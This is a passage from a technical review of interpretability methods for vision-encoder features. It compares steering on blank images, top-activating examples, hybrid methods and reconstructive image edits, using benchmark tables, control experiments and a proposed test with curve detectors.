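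| Source of the description | AUROC, middle layer | AUROC, later layer | Overlap, later layer | Synthetic activation, later layer | CLIP similarity, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.204 | 1.473 | 0.182 |
| Top images, masked | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.194 | 1.453 | 0.188 |
| Top images, heatmap | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.186 | 1.609 | 0.187 |
| Hybrid, masked | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.196 | 1.691 | 0.190 |
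| Hybrid, heatmap | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.183 | 2.156 | 0.186 |

When the description of a middle-layer feature comes from steering alone, a picture generated from it activates the feature more strongly than a random photograph about two times in three. With heatmaps, the rate rises to almost four in five.

In the later layer, steering performs nearly as well as masked images. The gap in AUROC shrinks from 0.048 to 0.009, and steering scores slightly higher on overlap and synthetic activation. Steering may improve partly because later features are easier to describe or draw, since every method has a higher AUROC there. But steering's AUROC rises the most, by 0.098, compared with 0.059 for masked images and 0.066 for heatmaps. Perhaps an intervention closer to the end of the encoder reaches the language model in a more recognizable form, though two layers from one encoder are too few to be sure.

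Steering still scores well below heatmaps on AUROC in both layers. AUROC may overstate this gap because it can miss contextual bias, but heatmaps also give the explainer real context that a blank image lacks.

Steering gives an output-based description of a feature, drawn from the text the language model produces when the feature is on. AUROC and synthetic activation instead test whether the things described switch the feature on. A description can therefore be right about the feature's effects and still score badly if the feature's causes are different. Steering does far better than chance on these scores, which suggests that the causes and effects of vision features often match.

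Average scores also don't show how often steering gives the best description of a feature. For every feature in Gemma 3's middle layer, Ferrando and colleagues ranked the three methods on each score and selected the description with the best total rank. The hybrid won most often, while steering alone and top images alone won at similar rates. The researchers then discarded features whose selected description had an overlap below 0.2 or a synthetic activation below 0.3. About 5,000 of the 7,690 features remained, so for roughly a third, the selected description missed at least one of these fairly modest thresholds.

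### Do the descriptions depend on the feature?

A language model told that a white image highlights something might produce a plausible description whatever the researchers add to the activations. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues took 1,000 features from Gemma 3's middle layer and repeated the procedure with random directions of the same length and with randomly permuted feature directions, both at the original steering strength. They masked the top images in this test.

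| Source of the description | Overlap | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.186 |
| Top images | 0.206 | 0.740 | 0.365 | 0.190 |
| Hybrid | 0.209 | 0.806 | 0.518 | 0.193 |
| Random directions | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
| Permuted directions | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.161 |

Pictures generated from the control descriptions barely activated the features and did slightly worse than random photographs. The good scores of real steering therefore depend on the feature's own direction, and neither the prompt nor the general disturbance of adding a vector explains them.

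The controls also show that the other scores have narrow useful ranges. A description unrelated to the feature still gets an overlap of about 0.15, probably because many descriptions fit a large part of a photograph, and the best method gets only 0.209. The tie between steering and masked images on overlap is therefore weaker evidence of equal quality than it appears. CLIP similarity has an even narrower range, from 0.179 for random directions to 0.193 for the hybrid.

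### The bird in the blank image

Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 3 the same prompt and white image without steering. The 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions correctly described a blank white space, but the 27-billion-parameter version, which was the explainer in the control experiment, described a stylized bird in flight, with curved wings and a streamlined body.

The researchers suggest that the unnatural input may be the cause. The prompt probably contributes too, since it states that the image highlights an element and requires the answer to begin by naming one. Vision-language models also tend to do this more generally. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses earlier work in which such models confidently answered questions about images that nobody had supplied.

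This matters most for features that steer weakly. If the added direction has little effect, the model may give the same description it would have given without steering. A researcher would then get a fluent sentence about a bird with no sign that the intervention had failed, whereas a smaller model would at least describe a white space. This is especially awkward because the method is meant to avoid naming birds by mistake.

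The random-direction controls show that steered descriptions are much better than chance on average, but a minority of them could still be the model's default answer. Comparing each steered description with the unsteered one would find those cases, as would allowing the model to answer that it sees nothing.

Pach and colleagues compared steered with unsteered answers, but only as averages. For each of 1,000 features, they asked LLaVA to describe a white image in one word and measured how similar the word was to the feature's top images. The average similarity was 0.212 without steering and 0.259 with it. Randomly paired images and class names averaged 0.185, and correct pairs averaged 0.283, so the increase from steering was about half the gap between random and correct pairs. With ordinary photographs instead of the white image, the average rose by a similar amount, from 0.211 to 0.263,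 but that test covered only ten features.

### Steering while showing the top images

The hybrid method, which Ferrando and colleagues call Steering-informed Top-k, first finds a feature's top images in the usual way. The researchers then add the feature's direction to the encoder's activations while the model processes those images, and ask what the highlighted elements have in common. This takes almost the same amount of computation as using top images alone, because adding a vector requires very little.

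In Gemma 3's middle layer, steering raised the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.788 with masked images and from 0.791 to 0.838 with heatmaps. In the 1,000-feature test, pictures generated from the hybrid's descriptions activated the features 42 per cent more strongly than those from masked images alone. The hybrid also did better than both other methods in InternVL3.

The results for the later layer do not quite support Ferrando and colleagues' conclusion that the hybrid is consistently the best method on every score. Steering alone has the highest overlap there, at 0.204. With heatmaps, the hybrid is also slightly below top images alone on both overlap and CLIP similarity. It is clearly ahead on the two scores that use generated pictures.

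Adding steering immediately improves descriptions based on top images, even when those images come from a smaller dataset. Searching a larger dataset also improves the descriptions, but the gains become small beyond about 15,000 images. These results make sense if the explainer mainly struggles to decide which of several shared patterns matters. A larger dataset supplies images that activate the feature more strongly, but they may still contain the same combination of bird and branches. Steering strengthens one element of that combination in what the language model receives.

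The hybrid's success is good evidence that steering provides information the explainer did not get from the images, but much weaker evidence that steering can replace the images. The images may limit the possible answers to a few candidates, so that steering only has to favor one of them. On a blank image, steering has to single out one concept from everything the model can describe, and an intervention strong enough to choose among a few candidates could be too weak to do that.

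The source of the hybrid's gain is also uncertain, because the controls with random and permuted directions used only the blank image. A matching control for the hybrid would show the model a feature's top images while steering with a different feature. If the gain disappeared, that would show it depends on steering with the correct feature, which seems likely given the other controls.

A higher score does not mean that steering has removed the bias of top images. In the later layer, the hybrid with heatmaps raised AUROC by 0.051 but did not improve overlap. It also corrected only a few of the cases where heatmaps led to a description of an animal and steering led to a description of the background. The hybrid with heatmaps is the best choice for descriptions that will generate activating pictures, but masking does more to make the description fit the active region.

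### Larger language models and agreement between methods

Steering relies on the language model to describe the feature, so Ferrando and colleagues compared the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), all three have the same image encoder, which Google kept frozen during training. The features and their directions are therefore identical, and differences in the explanations come from the language model and its connection to the encoder.

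The average overlap and CLIP similarity of the descriptions rose with each increase in model size. The overlap scores were all between 0.17 and 0.22, so the gain was small in absolute terms but not relative to the score's narrow useful range. Ferrando and colleagues expect steering to improve further as language models do. This is plausible, but better language models should also write better descriptions from top images, so larger models alone may not close the gap between the methods. Only the largest model described a bird in the blank image, so a model can write better descriptions on average and still respond worse to an empty input.

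Comparing the two methods can also help identify which descriptions to trust. Ferrando and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each feature's top-image description was to its steering description. In both Gemma 3 and InternVL3, top-image descriptions that were closer to the steering ones had higher overlap and CLIP scores. A researcher could sort thousands of descriptions by this similarity and check the ones on which the methods disagree.

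Agreement doesn't prove that both descriptions are right. Some features may be easy to describe, which would produce both agreement and high scores. The same language model also writes both descriptions, so a tendency to name animals could affect them in the same way. Disagreement may be more informative, because it identifies features with at least one wrong or incomplete description.

### Encoders and features that steering cannot explain

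Steering works only if a language model can interpret the encoder's activations. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Activation to Intervention* that Ferrando and colleagues' method relies on a space shared by images and language. Many vision models have no such connection to a language model. Researchers can add one by training a small adapter, even if the encoder learned only from images. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) steered features of one such encoder, DINOv2, through a version of LLaVA in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. But the description then depends on how well the adapter conveys what the encoder represents.

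Even with a suitable language model, many features have little recognizable effect. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the CLIP encoder in LLaVA. They set each feature's activation to 50 on a white image and asked LLaVA for one word. They named each feature after one of 1,197 concepts, based on its activations across a whole dataset. A feature's interpretability score measured how well its activations matched that concept, and its steerability score measured how close LLaVA's word was to the concept's name.

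| | Above-average steerability | Below-average steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Above-average interpretability | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Below-average interpretability | 25.0% | 36.3% |

The researchers emphasize that only about 19 per cent of features did well on both scores, but this figure depends on the cut-offs they chose. They used the average of each score, so a large share of features was bound to fall short on at least one, however good the features were.

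Of the features with above-average interpretability, 49 per cent also had above-average steerability, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. In DINOv2 the figures were 46 and 42 per cent. So a feature whose activations clearly match a concept is only slightly more likely than others to make the model name that concept.

The test probably understates what steering can reveal. A one-word answer cannot fully match a concept such as "floral design", for which the model answered "flower". Some of the assigned names may be wrong, and the fixed activation of 50 may have been unsuitable for many features. But a longer answer would probably not fix some of the failures, such as a feature named "toiletries" that made the model answer "strawberry".

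## Does steering find low-level features that top images miss?

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that steering is "particularly effective at surfacing lower-level features", although it scores worse than top images overall. This is plausible, because a blank image contains no object for the explainer to name in place of a texture. But their evidence consists of descriptions that won a vote, which doesn't show that top images missed those features, since top images can yield a description that is almost as good.

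### Counting the winning descriptions

The vote ranked steering, top images and the hybrid on four scores and selected about 5,000 descriptions of features in the middle layer of Gemma 3's image encoder. A bar chart shows how many of these descriptions came from each method and how abstract they were. Discussing the chart, Ferrando and colleagues write only that steering "allows obtaining these low-level features", a weaker claim than the one in their conclusion.

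Neither the paper nor its supplement explains who or what judged how abstract each description was. The researchers used Gemma 3 27B to sort descriptions into animals, backgrounds and others, so they may have used it for this too. The criteria matter because "a dense cluster of thin branches" could count as a low-level pattern or as part of a plant.

The vote also hides how close the losing descriptions came. Here is an invented set of ranks for one feature:

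| Source | Overlap | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP similarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Top images | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Steering wins despite ranking first on only one score, and the ranks don't show how large the differences are. If steering gave the description "a pattern of parallel stripes" and top images gave "stripes on an animal's coat", the chart would show a low-level win for steering, even though a reader could learn about the stripes from either description.

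The scores may also underrate low-level descriptions from every method. Two of the four scores use generated images, and Kopf and colleagues suspected that image generators handle phrases such as "white areas" poorly. The overlap score uses a segmentation model, which probably finds a bird more easily than a blur. The roughly 2,700 descriptions that the researchers discarded may therefore include some correct low-level ones.

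### Texture, depth and perspective

Ferrando and colleagues grouped the 5,000 winning descriptions by meaning into 30 clusters, and Gemma 3 27B named each cluster based on 20 of its descriptions. Two clusters were named "Repeating patterns/textures" and "Surface texture/patterns", which shows that many winning descriptions concern texture. However, the 5,000 descriptions came from all three methods, so the clusters do not show that finding texture features required steering.

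The researchers also searched the descriptions for depth and perspective, which earlier work had linked to DINOv2 alone. That work was by Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 6,144 features on the final layers of three models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (the type of encoder in Gemma 3) and an image classifier. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all three shared one list of features, so the researchers could compare how often the same feature was active in each model. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three models' shares of a feature's activations above a threshold, its entropy is

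H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) ÷ log 3

A feature's entropy score is 1 if it is active equally often in all three models and 0 if it is active in only one. A feature with 98 per cent of its activations in one model and 1 per cent in each of the others scores about 0.1. Thasarathan and colleagues found some low-entropy features that were active only in DINOv2. These responded to lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes viewed at an angle, groups of objects at different distances and surfaces sloping uphill.

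Using steering, Ferrando and colleagues described one feature in Gemma 3's SigLIP encoder as a long, receding perspective with converging lines, which closely matches the DINOv2 features. Their description of a depth feature, a "blurred, out-of-focus background creating a sense of depth", is a looser match, because the depth features in DINOv2 concerned the arrangement of objects and the slope of the ground. Blur can still be a cue to depth. Fel and colleagues found that the DINOv2 features that matter most for estimating depth include some that respond to perspective lines, some to soft shadows and some to abrupt changes in fine detail or texture.

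Ferrando and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal. It also conflicts less with the earlier work than it seems to, because they searched a middle layer, while Thasarathan and colleagues compared final layers. SigLIP could represent perspective in a middle layer and no longer have a separate feature for it in the final one. The finding is less surprising given that *DepthCues* (2024) reports that several recent vision models pick up cues people use to judge depth in a single image.

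The DINOv2 features are also evidence that examples can reveal perspective. Thasarathan and colleagues illustrated these features with heatmaps over photographs, as they did for features such as yellow, blue and thin, wiry objects. To show that steering was necessary in SigLIP, researchers would need to search the top-image descriptions of the same features and find no mention of depth or perspective, but Ferrando and colleagues do not report such a search.

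### Could steering make any feature look like a texture?

Steering adds the same vector at every position of a uniform white image. In an ordinary photograph, by contrast, a feature for eyes would be active on a few patches, with other features active around them. A picture with the same content in every patch is usually a texture or a repeating pattern, so the language model may describe a pattern even when the feature responds to an object. Ferrando and colleagues did not test this conjecture, which is based on how the method works.

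The control experiments rule out an extreme version of this problem, in which steering produces texture descriptions unrelated to the feature. Such descriptions would score about as badly as those from random directions, and on average steering scored far better. But the controls do not rule out descriptions that present an object as a pattern. Suppose a feature responds to birds and steering yields "a pattern of overlapping feathers". Pictures generated from that description would probably activate the feature, and the feathers would cover much of the area where it was active. The description would then score well and count as low-level, even though the feature itself is not low-level.

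The prompt could add to this tendency. For both steering and top images, the instruction is to describe the visual patterns of anything that is not an abstract concept, which, read literally, includes a dog. The model will probably still name a dog that is visible in the top images, but it has less reason to name one when it is steered on a blank image.

An invented example shows why a count of low-level descriptions cannot settle the matter. Suppose 200 of 1,000 features are low-level and the other 800 respond to objects:

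| Source | Low-level features described as low-level | Object features described as low-level | Share of low-level descriptions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 180 | 320 | 36% |
| Top images | 120 | 40 | 75% |

Steering finds 60 low-level features that top images miss, but it also mislabels 280 more object features. Choosing the highest-scoring explanation for each feature would remove some of these errors, but probably not ones like the feathers example.

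Researchers could measure the tendency by counting how many existing descriptions from random directions concern patterns. If most do, the procedure itself favours patterns. Researchers could also steer only a small block of patches and see whether the description changes from "feathers" to "bird".

### Low-level features that people find from examples

People can identify many low-level features from top images if they also see the patch that activates the feature most. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) labelled 6,600 SAE features by hand, 200 from each layer they studied in CLIP, DINOv2 and an image classifier. They found that features were much easier to interpret when the usual display also included the top patch and the class of the image it came from. Early-layer features that had seemed meaningless turned out to respond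 to small patterns within a patch. One responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the grid of patches.

The labels included colours, lines, edges and curves, mostly in early layers, and objects became more common in later ones. In a separate blind test, Kim and colleagues and 16 people from outside the field rated a mixture of SAE features and single neurons for interpretability. Features were easier to interpret in the early and late layers than in the middle ones, where some responded to the space between two objects or to vanishing points. Ferrando and colleagues made their chart from a middle layer, so they may have tested steering where examples are hardest to interpret.

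This study used human explainers, and a language model might do worse with the same display. Still, the study suggests that explainers miss some low-level features because of how the images are shown. A green heatmap changes the colours underneath it, and a mask adds straight edges around the visible patches. An explainer told to ignore these effects could still miss a feature that responds to a colour or an edge. An enlarged view of the top patch would avoid both problems, and might reduce steering's advantage.

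Steering may also be least reliable in early layers, where low-level features are most common. Ferrando and colleagues did not steer those layers, but steering's AUROC was lower in the middle layer than in the later one. If it is lower still in early layers, steering would produce poor explanations for many of the colour and line features that people could label from patches.

Both methods would probably miss some low-level features. Kim and colleagues found position detectors, which are active on particular rows, columns or patches of the image. They identified these by averaging each feature's activation at every position over many images. Five top images may share no visible content that explains such a feature, and steering by adding its direction at every position removes the difference between positions that defines it.

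### Do explainers name objects and miss their colours?

Meissen and colleagues tested an explainer on directions whose intended meaning they knew. They used computer-generated faces with labels for 14 attributes and trained a linear classifier on DINOv3's activations to find a direction for each attribute. GPT-4.1 then described the direction after seeing faces with high activation and a random selection of faces with low activation. These are six of the results:

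| Attribute | Description |
|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Wearing glasses |
| Beard | Beard or facial hair on chin/jaw |
| Blonde hair | Light blonde hair and pale pigmentation |
| Grey hair | White or gray hair (signs of aging) |
| Red lipstick | Dark/black lipstick |
| Dark hair | Visible natural hair (no head coverings) |

GPT-4.1 made its clearest errors on colour. It described two of the four colour attributes wrongly, though it named the right object both times, and it got the other ten attributes roughly right. This fits the idea that explainers identify objects more readily than their low-level properties, but two errors are little evidence. The classifiers may also be partly responsible, because a direction trained to detect red lipstick could also respond to dark lipstick.

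These errors barely show in the average scores. When GPT-4.1 used the descriptions to predict which faces activated each direction, the average F1 score was 85.2, compared with 88.2 for the true attribute names. Meissen and colleagues also generated pairs of faces that differed in the attribute, by steering a face's representation up and down along the direction. Descriptions from these pairs scored 87.5. Steering helped slightly, but the paper does not list the individual descriptions from these pairs, so it is unclear whether they got the colours right.

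Meissen and colleagues also show why a wrong description can score well. Suppose a feature tracks a certain texture with an F1 score of φ, and the description names an object instead. If the object is present in a fraction *c* of the images with the texture, and the texture in the same fraction of the images with the object, the description's F1 score is about

F1 ≈ c × φ

With fur and dogs, for example, *c* might be 0.9 and φ 0.95, which gives a score of 0.86 for "dog". A feature that actually responds to dogs, but less accurately, could get the same score. This calculation assumes the feature's errors are independent of how often fur and dogs occur together.

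Choosing different examples may recover some low-level features without steering. In tissue samples, a feature for pale staining may activate most strongly on empty slides, which are pale but not typical of what the feature detects. In this dataset, descriptions scored 63.6 when based on the most extreme images and 69.9 when based on a random selection from above the 40th percentile of activation. For satellite images, the score rose from 65.0 to 71.2 with a selection from above the 50th percentile. For faces, where such outliers were less of a problem, the most extreme images did nearly as well as the best selection.

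Other benchmarks provide less evidence about low-level features. Before comparing types of explanation, Gu and colleagues remove features that activate more strongly on backgrounds, which probably excludes many features for textures and blur.

### A test with known low-level features

A decisive test would use features whose low-level meaning researchers have established without either method. Curve detectors are good candidates. Kim and colleagues plotted the activation of curve detectors in the classifier's second layer against the angle of the curve. Each detector responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full range. SAEs can also supply more candidates than single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to find curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set.

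The test could run as follows:

1. Train SAEs on early and middle layers of an encoder that is connected to a language model.
2. Draw simple images that vary one property at a time, such as the angle of a curve, the colour of a surface or the amount of blur.
3. Select features that respond to one property and keep doing so when the others change. Check them on photographs too, in case they also respond to an object.
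4. Add a comparison group of object features that respond to the object on many backgrounds and with many textures.
5. Write down what each feature responds to before generating any descriptions.
6. Describe every feature by steering, from top images and with the hybrid, using the same language model. Include a version of the top images that shows enlarged patches.
7. Have judges compare the descriptions with the known answers without knowing which method produced them.

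The test needs object features as well, because a method that called everything a texture would do very well on textures alone. The claim would hold if steering identified more of the low-level features than top images did, without describing more of the object features as low-level. If enlarged patches did as well as steering, the problem would be how the top images were displayed.

A few hundred features could be enough to tell whether one method is better. Suppose steering correctly explains 40 low-level features that top images get wrong, top images correctly explain 20 that steering gets wrong, and the methods agree on the rest. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 1 to 2 per cent of the time.

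Researchers already have most of what they need to test this. Some of the features that Kim and colleagues labelled come from CLIP, and LLaVA connects a CLIP encoder to a language model. The SAEs would have to match the version of CLIP in LLaVA. Most of the existing labels could not serve as the correct answers, because people wrote them after looking at top images, so using them would favour explanations based on top images. The curve detectors avoid this problem because their tuning to an angle is separate evidence of what they detect.

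## Can edited image reconstructions separate features that fire in the same place?

A mask can separate a bird from the branch it sits on because the two occupy different patches, but it cannot separate two properties of the bird's feathers, which occupy the same patches. Gu and colleagues show two SAE features that activate on nearly the same patches of nearly the same images, although one corresponds to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. This problem is worst with fine-grained categories, such as bird species or car models, where every picture shows the same kind of object and the features distinguish its details.

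Their method, Reconstructive SAE Intervention (RecSAEI), weakens or strengthens one feature and reconstructs an image from the altered activations. Differences between the weakened and strengthened images are evidence of what the feature contributes. Ferrando and colleagues also steer features, but they get a description in words, which requires an encoder connected to a language model. RecSAEI requires a decoder that can reconstruct images from the encoder's activations.

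### Earlier methods of editing images

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) addresses the same problem, that heatmaps show where a feature is active but not what it responds to there. The method edits a photograph to raise a feature's activation, with a penalty that keeps the network's other activations close to the original ones. In a test, people chose which of two similar images activated a feature strongly. They were right 50.3 per cent of the time with no explanation, 55.9 per cent after seeing top-activating images and 58.4 per cent after seeing edited images. The paper reports the difference between edited and top-activating images as significant, but the standard errors were about five points, so I would not put much weight on it.

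This kind of editing can add things that were not in the original image. Editing a photograph of an iguana to excite a classifier's output for school buses changed the picture a lot. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana.

Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) came closer to RecSAEI in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*. They trained a classifier that makes predictions from a list of learned concepts, and linked the concepts to an image generator so that they could multiply one concept's activation by four and regenerate the picture. Doing this for one concept enlarged the red eye of a bronzed cowbird. For another, it increased both the squint and the beard in portraits. An edited picture can therefore also be ambiguous, if one feature changes two things at once.

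### From an edited activation to an edited picture

Parekh and colleagues trained their concepts together with the link to the generator, whereas RecSAEI explains features of an existing encoder. It works as follows:

1. Run a photograph that activates the feature through the encoder, up to the second-to-last layer, where the SAE operates.
2. Select the patches where the feature is most active.
3. Multiply the feature's activation on those patches by a factor γ.
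4. Add the resulting change to the original activation vectors.
5. Run the last layer of the encoder and have the decoder draw the picture.
6. Repeat with other values of γ and compare the pictures.

For feature *i* on a selected patch *p*, the edited vector is

**x**ₚ′ = **x**ₚ + (γ − 1) fᵢ(**x**ₚ) **d**ᵢ

where fᵢ(**x**ₚ) is the feature's activation on the patch and **d**ᵢ is its decoder direction. If the activation is 5, then γ = 0 subtracts 5**d**ᵢ and removes the feature, γ = 1 changes nothing, and γ = 2 adds another 5**d**ᵢ. Where the feature is inactive, the change is zero for every γ, so the method cannot put a school bus into an iguana in the way that optimisation can.

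Gu and colleagues edit the feature's activation and take the difference between the SAE's reconstructions of the vector with and without the edit. The constant and all the other features cancel, leaving only the term in the equation. Using the edited reconstruction itself would be simpler, but an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and its errors would show up in the picture along with the edit.

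The method edits the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80 per cent of the feature's total activation in the image, with a minimum of four patches. For example, if the activations are 10, 6, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the total is 25 and the method edits the first four patches, which hold 21. It therefore makes fewer changes to parts of the image where the feature is only faintly active.

The decoder is a separate network. *RAE-AR* (2026) describes how researchers train this type of decoder. They freeze the encoder and train the decoder to rebuild photographs from the encoder's output. The training penalizes differences in pixels and overall appearance, and includes an adversarial term, which rewards pictures that another network classifies as real. The decoder may therefore fill in plausible details that the encoder did not supply.

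The decoder may also lose real details. Gu and colleagues take their decoders from *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which found that reconstructions improve greatly when the decoder receives the sum of several encoder layers instead of only the last. RecSAEI uses the last-layer version. The right comparison for an edited picture is therefore the decoder's unedited reconstruction (γ = 1), since the original photograph may differ from both.

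In the bird photographs, comparing one feature's top images with images that barely activate it suggested that the feature represented pale tail feathers. But it could also have represented the tail's pose, its prominence or whether the bird was in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail a brighter white in the edited image, which favoured colour over the other explanations. Gu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method, so it does not show how often an edit is this clear.

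### Features of the whole image

Some vision models also have a token that doesn't correspond to any patch and gathers information from the whole image. This token's features are more closely connected to the model's predictions than patch features are, but the decoder reconstructs the image only from patches, so editing the token would not change the picture. Gu and colleagues therefore trace each whole-image feature back to the patch features that support it.

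They first calculate the gradient **g**ₚ, which gives the effect of a small change at patch *p* on the whole-image feature. They keep the patches that account for 80 per cent of the gradient's total size, then score each patch feature by

σᵢ = Σₚ |fᵢ(**x**ₚ) (**g**ₚ · **d**ᵢ)|

The term in parentheses measures how sensitive the whole-image feature is to patch feature *i*. The score multiplies this by the activation because a patch feature that could strongly affect the whole-image feature may be absent from the image. When the researchers ranked features by sensitivity alone, 96 per cent of the top 128 were inactive on all the selected patches. Finally, they add a weighted combination of the highest-scoring features' decoder directions to the patches and decode the result.

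They compared this with pushing the patches directly along the gradient. At one strength, the direct push raised the target feature by 342.5 inside the encoder, but when they ran the decoded picture through the encoder again, the feature had fallen by 18.5. Combining 256 patch features raised it by 99.8 inside the encoder and by 33.9 after re-encoding. Strengthening one whole-image feature with this method gradually turned a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

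The tracing also links these features to the "Elsewhere" features that Fel and colleagues described, which are active around an object and depend on its presence. For all three whole-image features that Gu and colleagues break down in detail, the highest-scoring patch feature was an Elsewhere feature.

### Guessing which image activates a feature more

To test the edits as explanations, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, evidence about a feature and asked it to guess which of two new photographs activated the feature more. Chance accuracy was 50 per cent. They used 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and encoder, with five pairs of photographs per feature.

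The two photographs in a pair had to be more similar, as measured by the encoder, than 99 per cent of random pairs, and the feature's activation on one could be at most 15 per cent of its activation on the other. These requirements make the test much harder than the human version in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). The photographs in that version came from opposite extremes of a feature's activation range and did not have to look alike. Participants chose correctly between them 92 per cent of the time.

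The datasets were two collections of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB), one of car photographs, and ImageNet. The encoders were DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, newer versions of DINOv2 and SigLIP. In the table, "edits" means reconstructions with the feature weakened and strengthened, and "low" means photographs with low activation. The description is a sentence the same model wrote from the top images.

| Dataset, encoder | Description | Top images | Top + edits | Top + low | Top + low + edits |
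|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8% | 66.3% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0% | 64.3% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5% | 67.4% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
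| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

Low-activation photographs help more than edits in every row. Across the six combinations with birds or cars, they raise accuracy by an average of 6.0 percentage points over top images alone, while edits raise it by 1.5. They also take less extra work, because the search for top images already computes every photograph's activation, whereas edits require a decoder trained for the specific encoder.

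Edits still seem to provide information that the photographs do not. When the model has already seen low-activation photographs, edits raise accuracy by an average of 1.4 points for birds and cars, almost as much as when it hasn't. If edits and photographs ruled out the same wrong answers, edits should add much less once the model has seen the photographs. Each gain is close to the size of the sampling error, which is at least 0.6 points for an accuracy based on 5,000 pairs, but all six gains are positive.

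On ImageNet with DINOv3, adding edits to the top images lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, a drop too large to attribute easily to chance. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's broader categories make the right photograph easier to identify from the examples. That would explain a small gain from the edits, but not a loss. Perhaps the edited pictures made an already clear pattern harder for the model to pick out.

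The test does not directly measure whether edits can separate two features that are active in the same place, because Gu and colleagues drew the 1,000 features at random. They first removed features that were active too often, almost never or largely on the background. A direct test would use pairs of features with nearly identical heatmaps and have a judge match each edited picture to the right feature.

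### Why low-activation images help

Two features can have the same top images but respond differently to other images. Suppose one feature responds to any barred breast and the other only to dense bars. The top images of both may show densely barred birds, with the same patches highlighted. But a bird with a few widely spaced bars would activate only the first feature, so including it among the second feature's low-activation images would reveal that the second feature depends on density.

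Contrast images would fail to separate the two features only if both were active on every image. An edit could still separate them then, if their decoder directions had visibly different effects. But an SAE is unlikely to learn such a pair, because if their activations always rose and fell in proportion, a single feature could replace both, and the SAE would need fewer active features to rebuild the same vectors. This is probably one reason ordinary photographs do so well in the test.

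The choice of photographs matters, however. Most SAE features are inactive on most images, so a huge number tie for the lowest activation. A bird with no bars would not show whether a feature responds to the presence of bars or to their density. Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, look for closer contrasts. They average the network's activations over a feature's top images, leaving out the feature itself, and select images that match this average but activate the feature weakly. They then discard any word that describes both the top images and the weakly activating ones.

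One feature's top images showed komondors, white dogs with long, corded coats. The two highest-scoring words were "white" and "dog", but both also applied to the low-activation images. Discarding them left "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". This corrects errors where an explainer names the animal instead of its texture, and it requires no intervention.

The rule can also discard correct words. If a feature responded only to dogs that were both white and shaggy, a smooth-haired white dog and a shaggy brown dog would both activate it weakly, and the rule might remove "white", "shaggy" and "dog". Kalibhat and colleagues report that people preferred their method's descriptions to those of two earlier methods 86 per cent of the time. But they asked people which words fitted the top images and not the low-activation ones, and only their method was designed to meet that criterion.

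Meissen and colleagues' test of matched real images showed that close contrasts do not always help, either. Looser contrasts can still be useful. Borowski and colleagues found that people tended to do better when they saw minimally activating images as well as top-activating ones.

### Do edits improve a written description?

In most of the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Terra was given the evidence itself when it guessed, so it could have done well by matching pictures without identifying what the feature represents. To check this, Gu and colleagues took 200 features from NABirds and DINOv3 and had the model write one sentence from each kind of evidence, then guess from the sentence alone.

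| Evidence | Guessing from the sentence | Guessing from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Top images + edits | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Top + low-activation images | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 72.9% |

Low-activation photographs raise accuracy by 6.0 points when the model sees the images and by 4.4 points when it sees only the sentence, so a sentence can convey most of their benefit. Adding edits to these photographs raises accuracy by another 3.5 points when the model sees the images, but gives no gain when it sees only the sentence. Gu and colleagues suggest that one sentence cannot hold all the information in the images. The edits may also help the model match images in ways it cannot describe, or in ways that have little to do with the property a reader would want named.

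This result is the more relevant one for anyone who needs written labels, and it favours low-activation photographs. But it comes from only 1,000 pairs, and the choice of features seems to matter a lot. In another experiment with 200 features from the same dataset and encoder, top images with a heatmap scored 70.6 per cent instead of 63.4.

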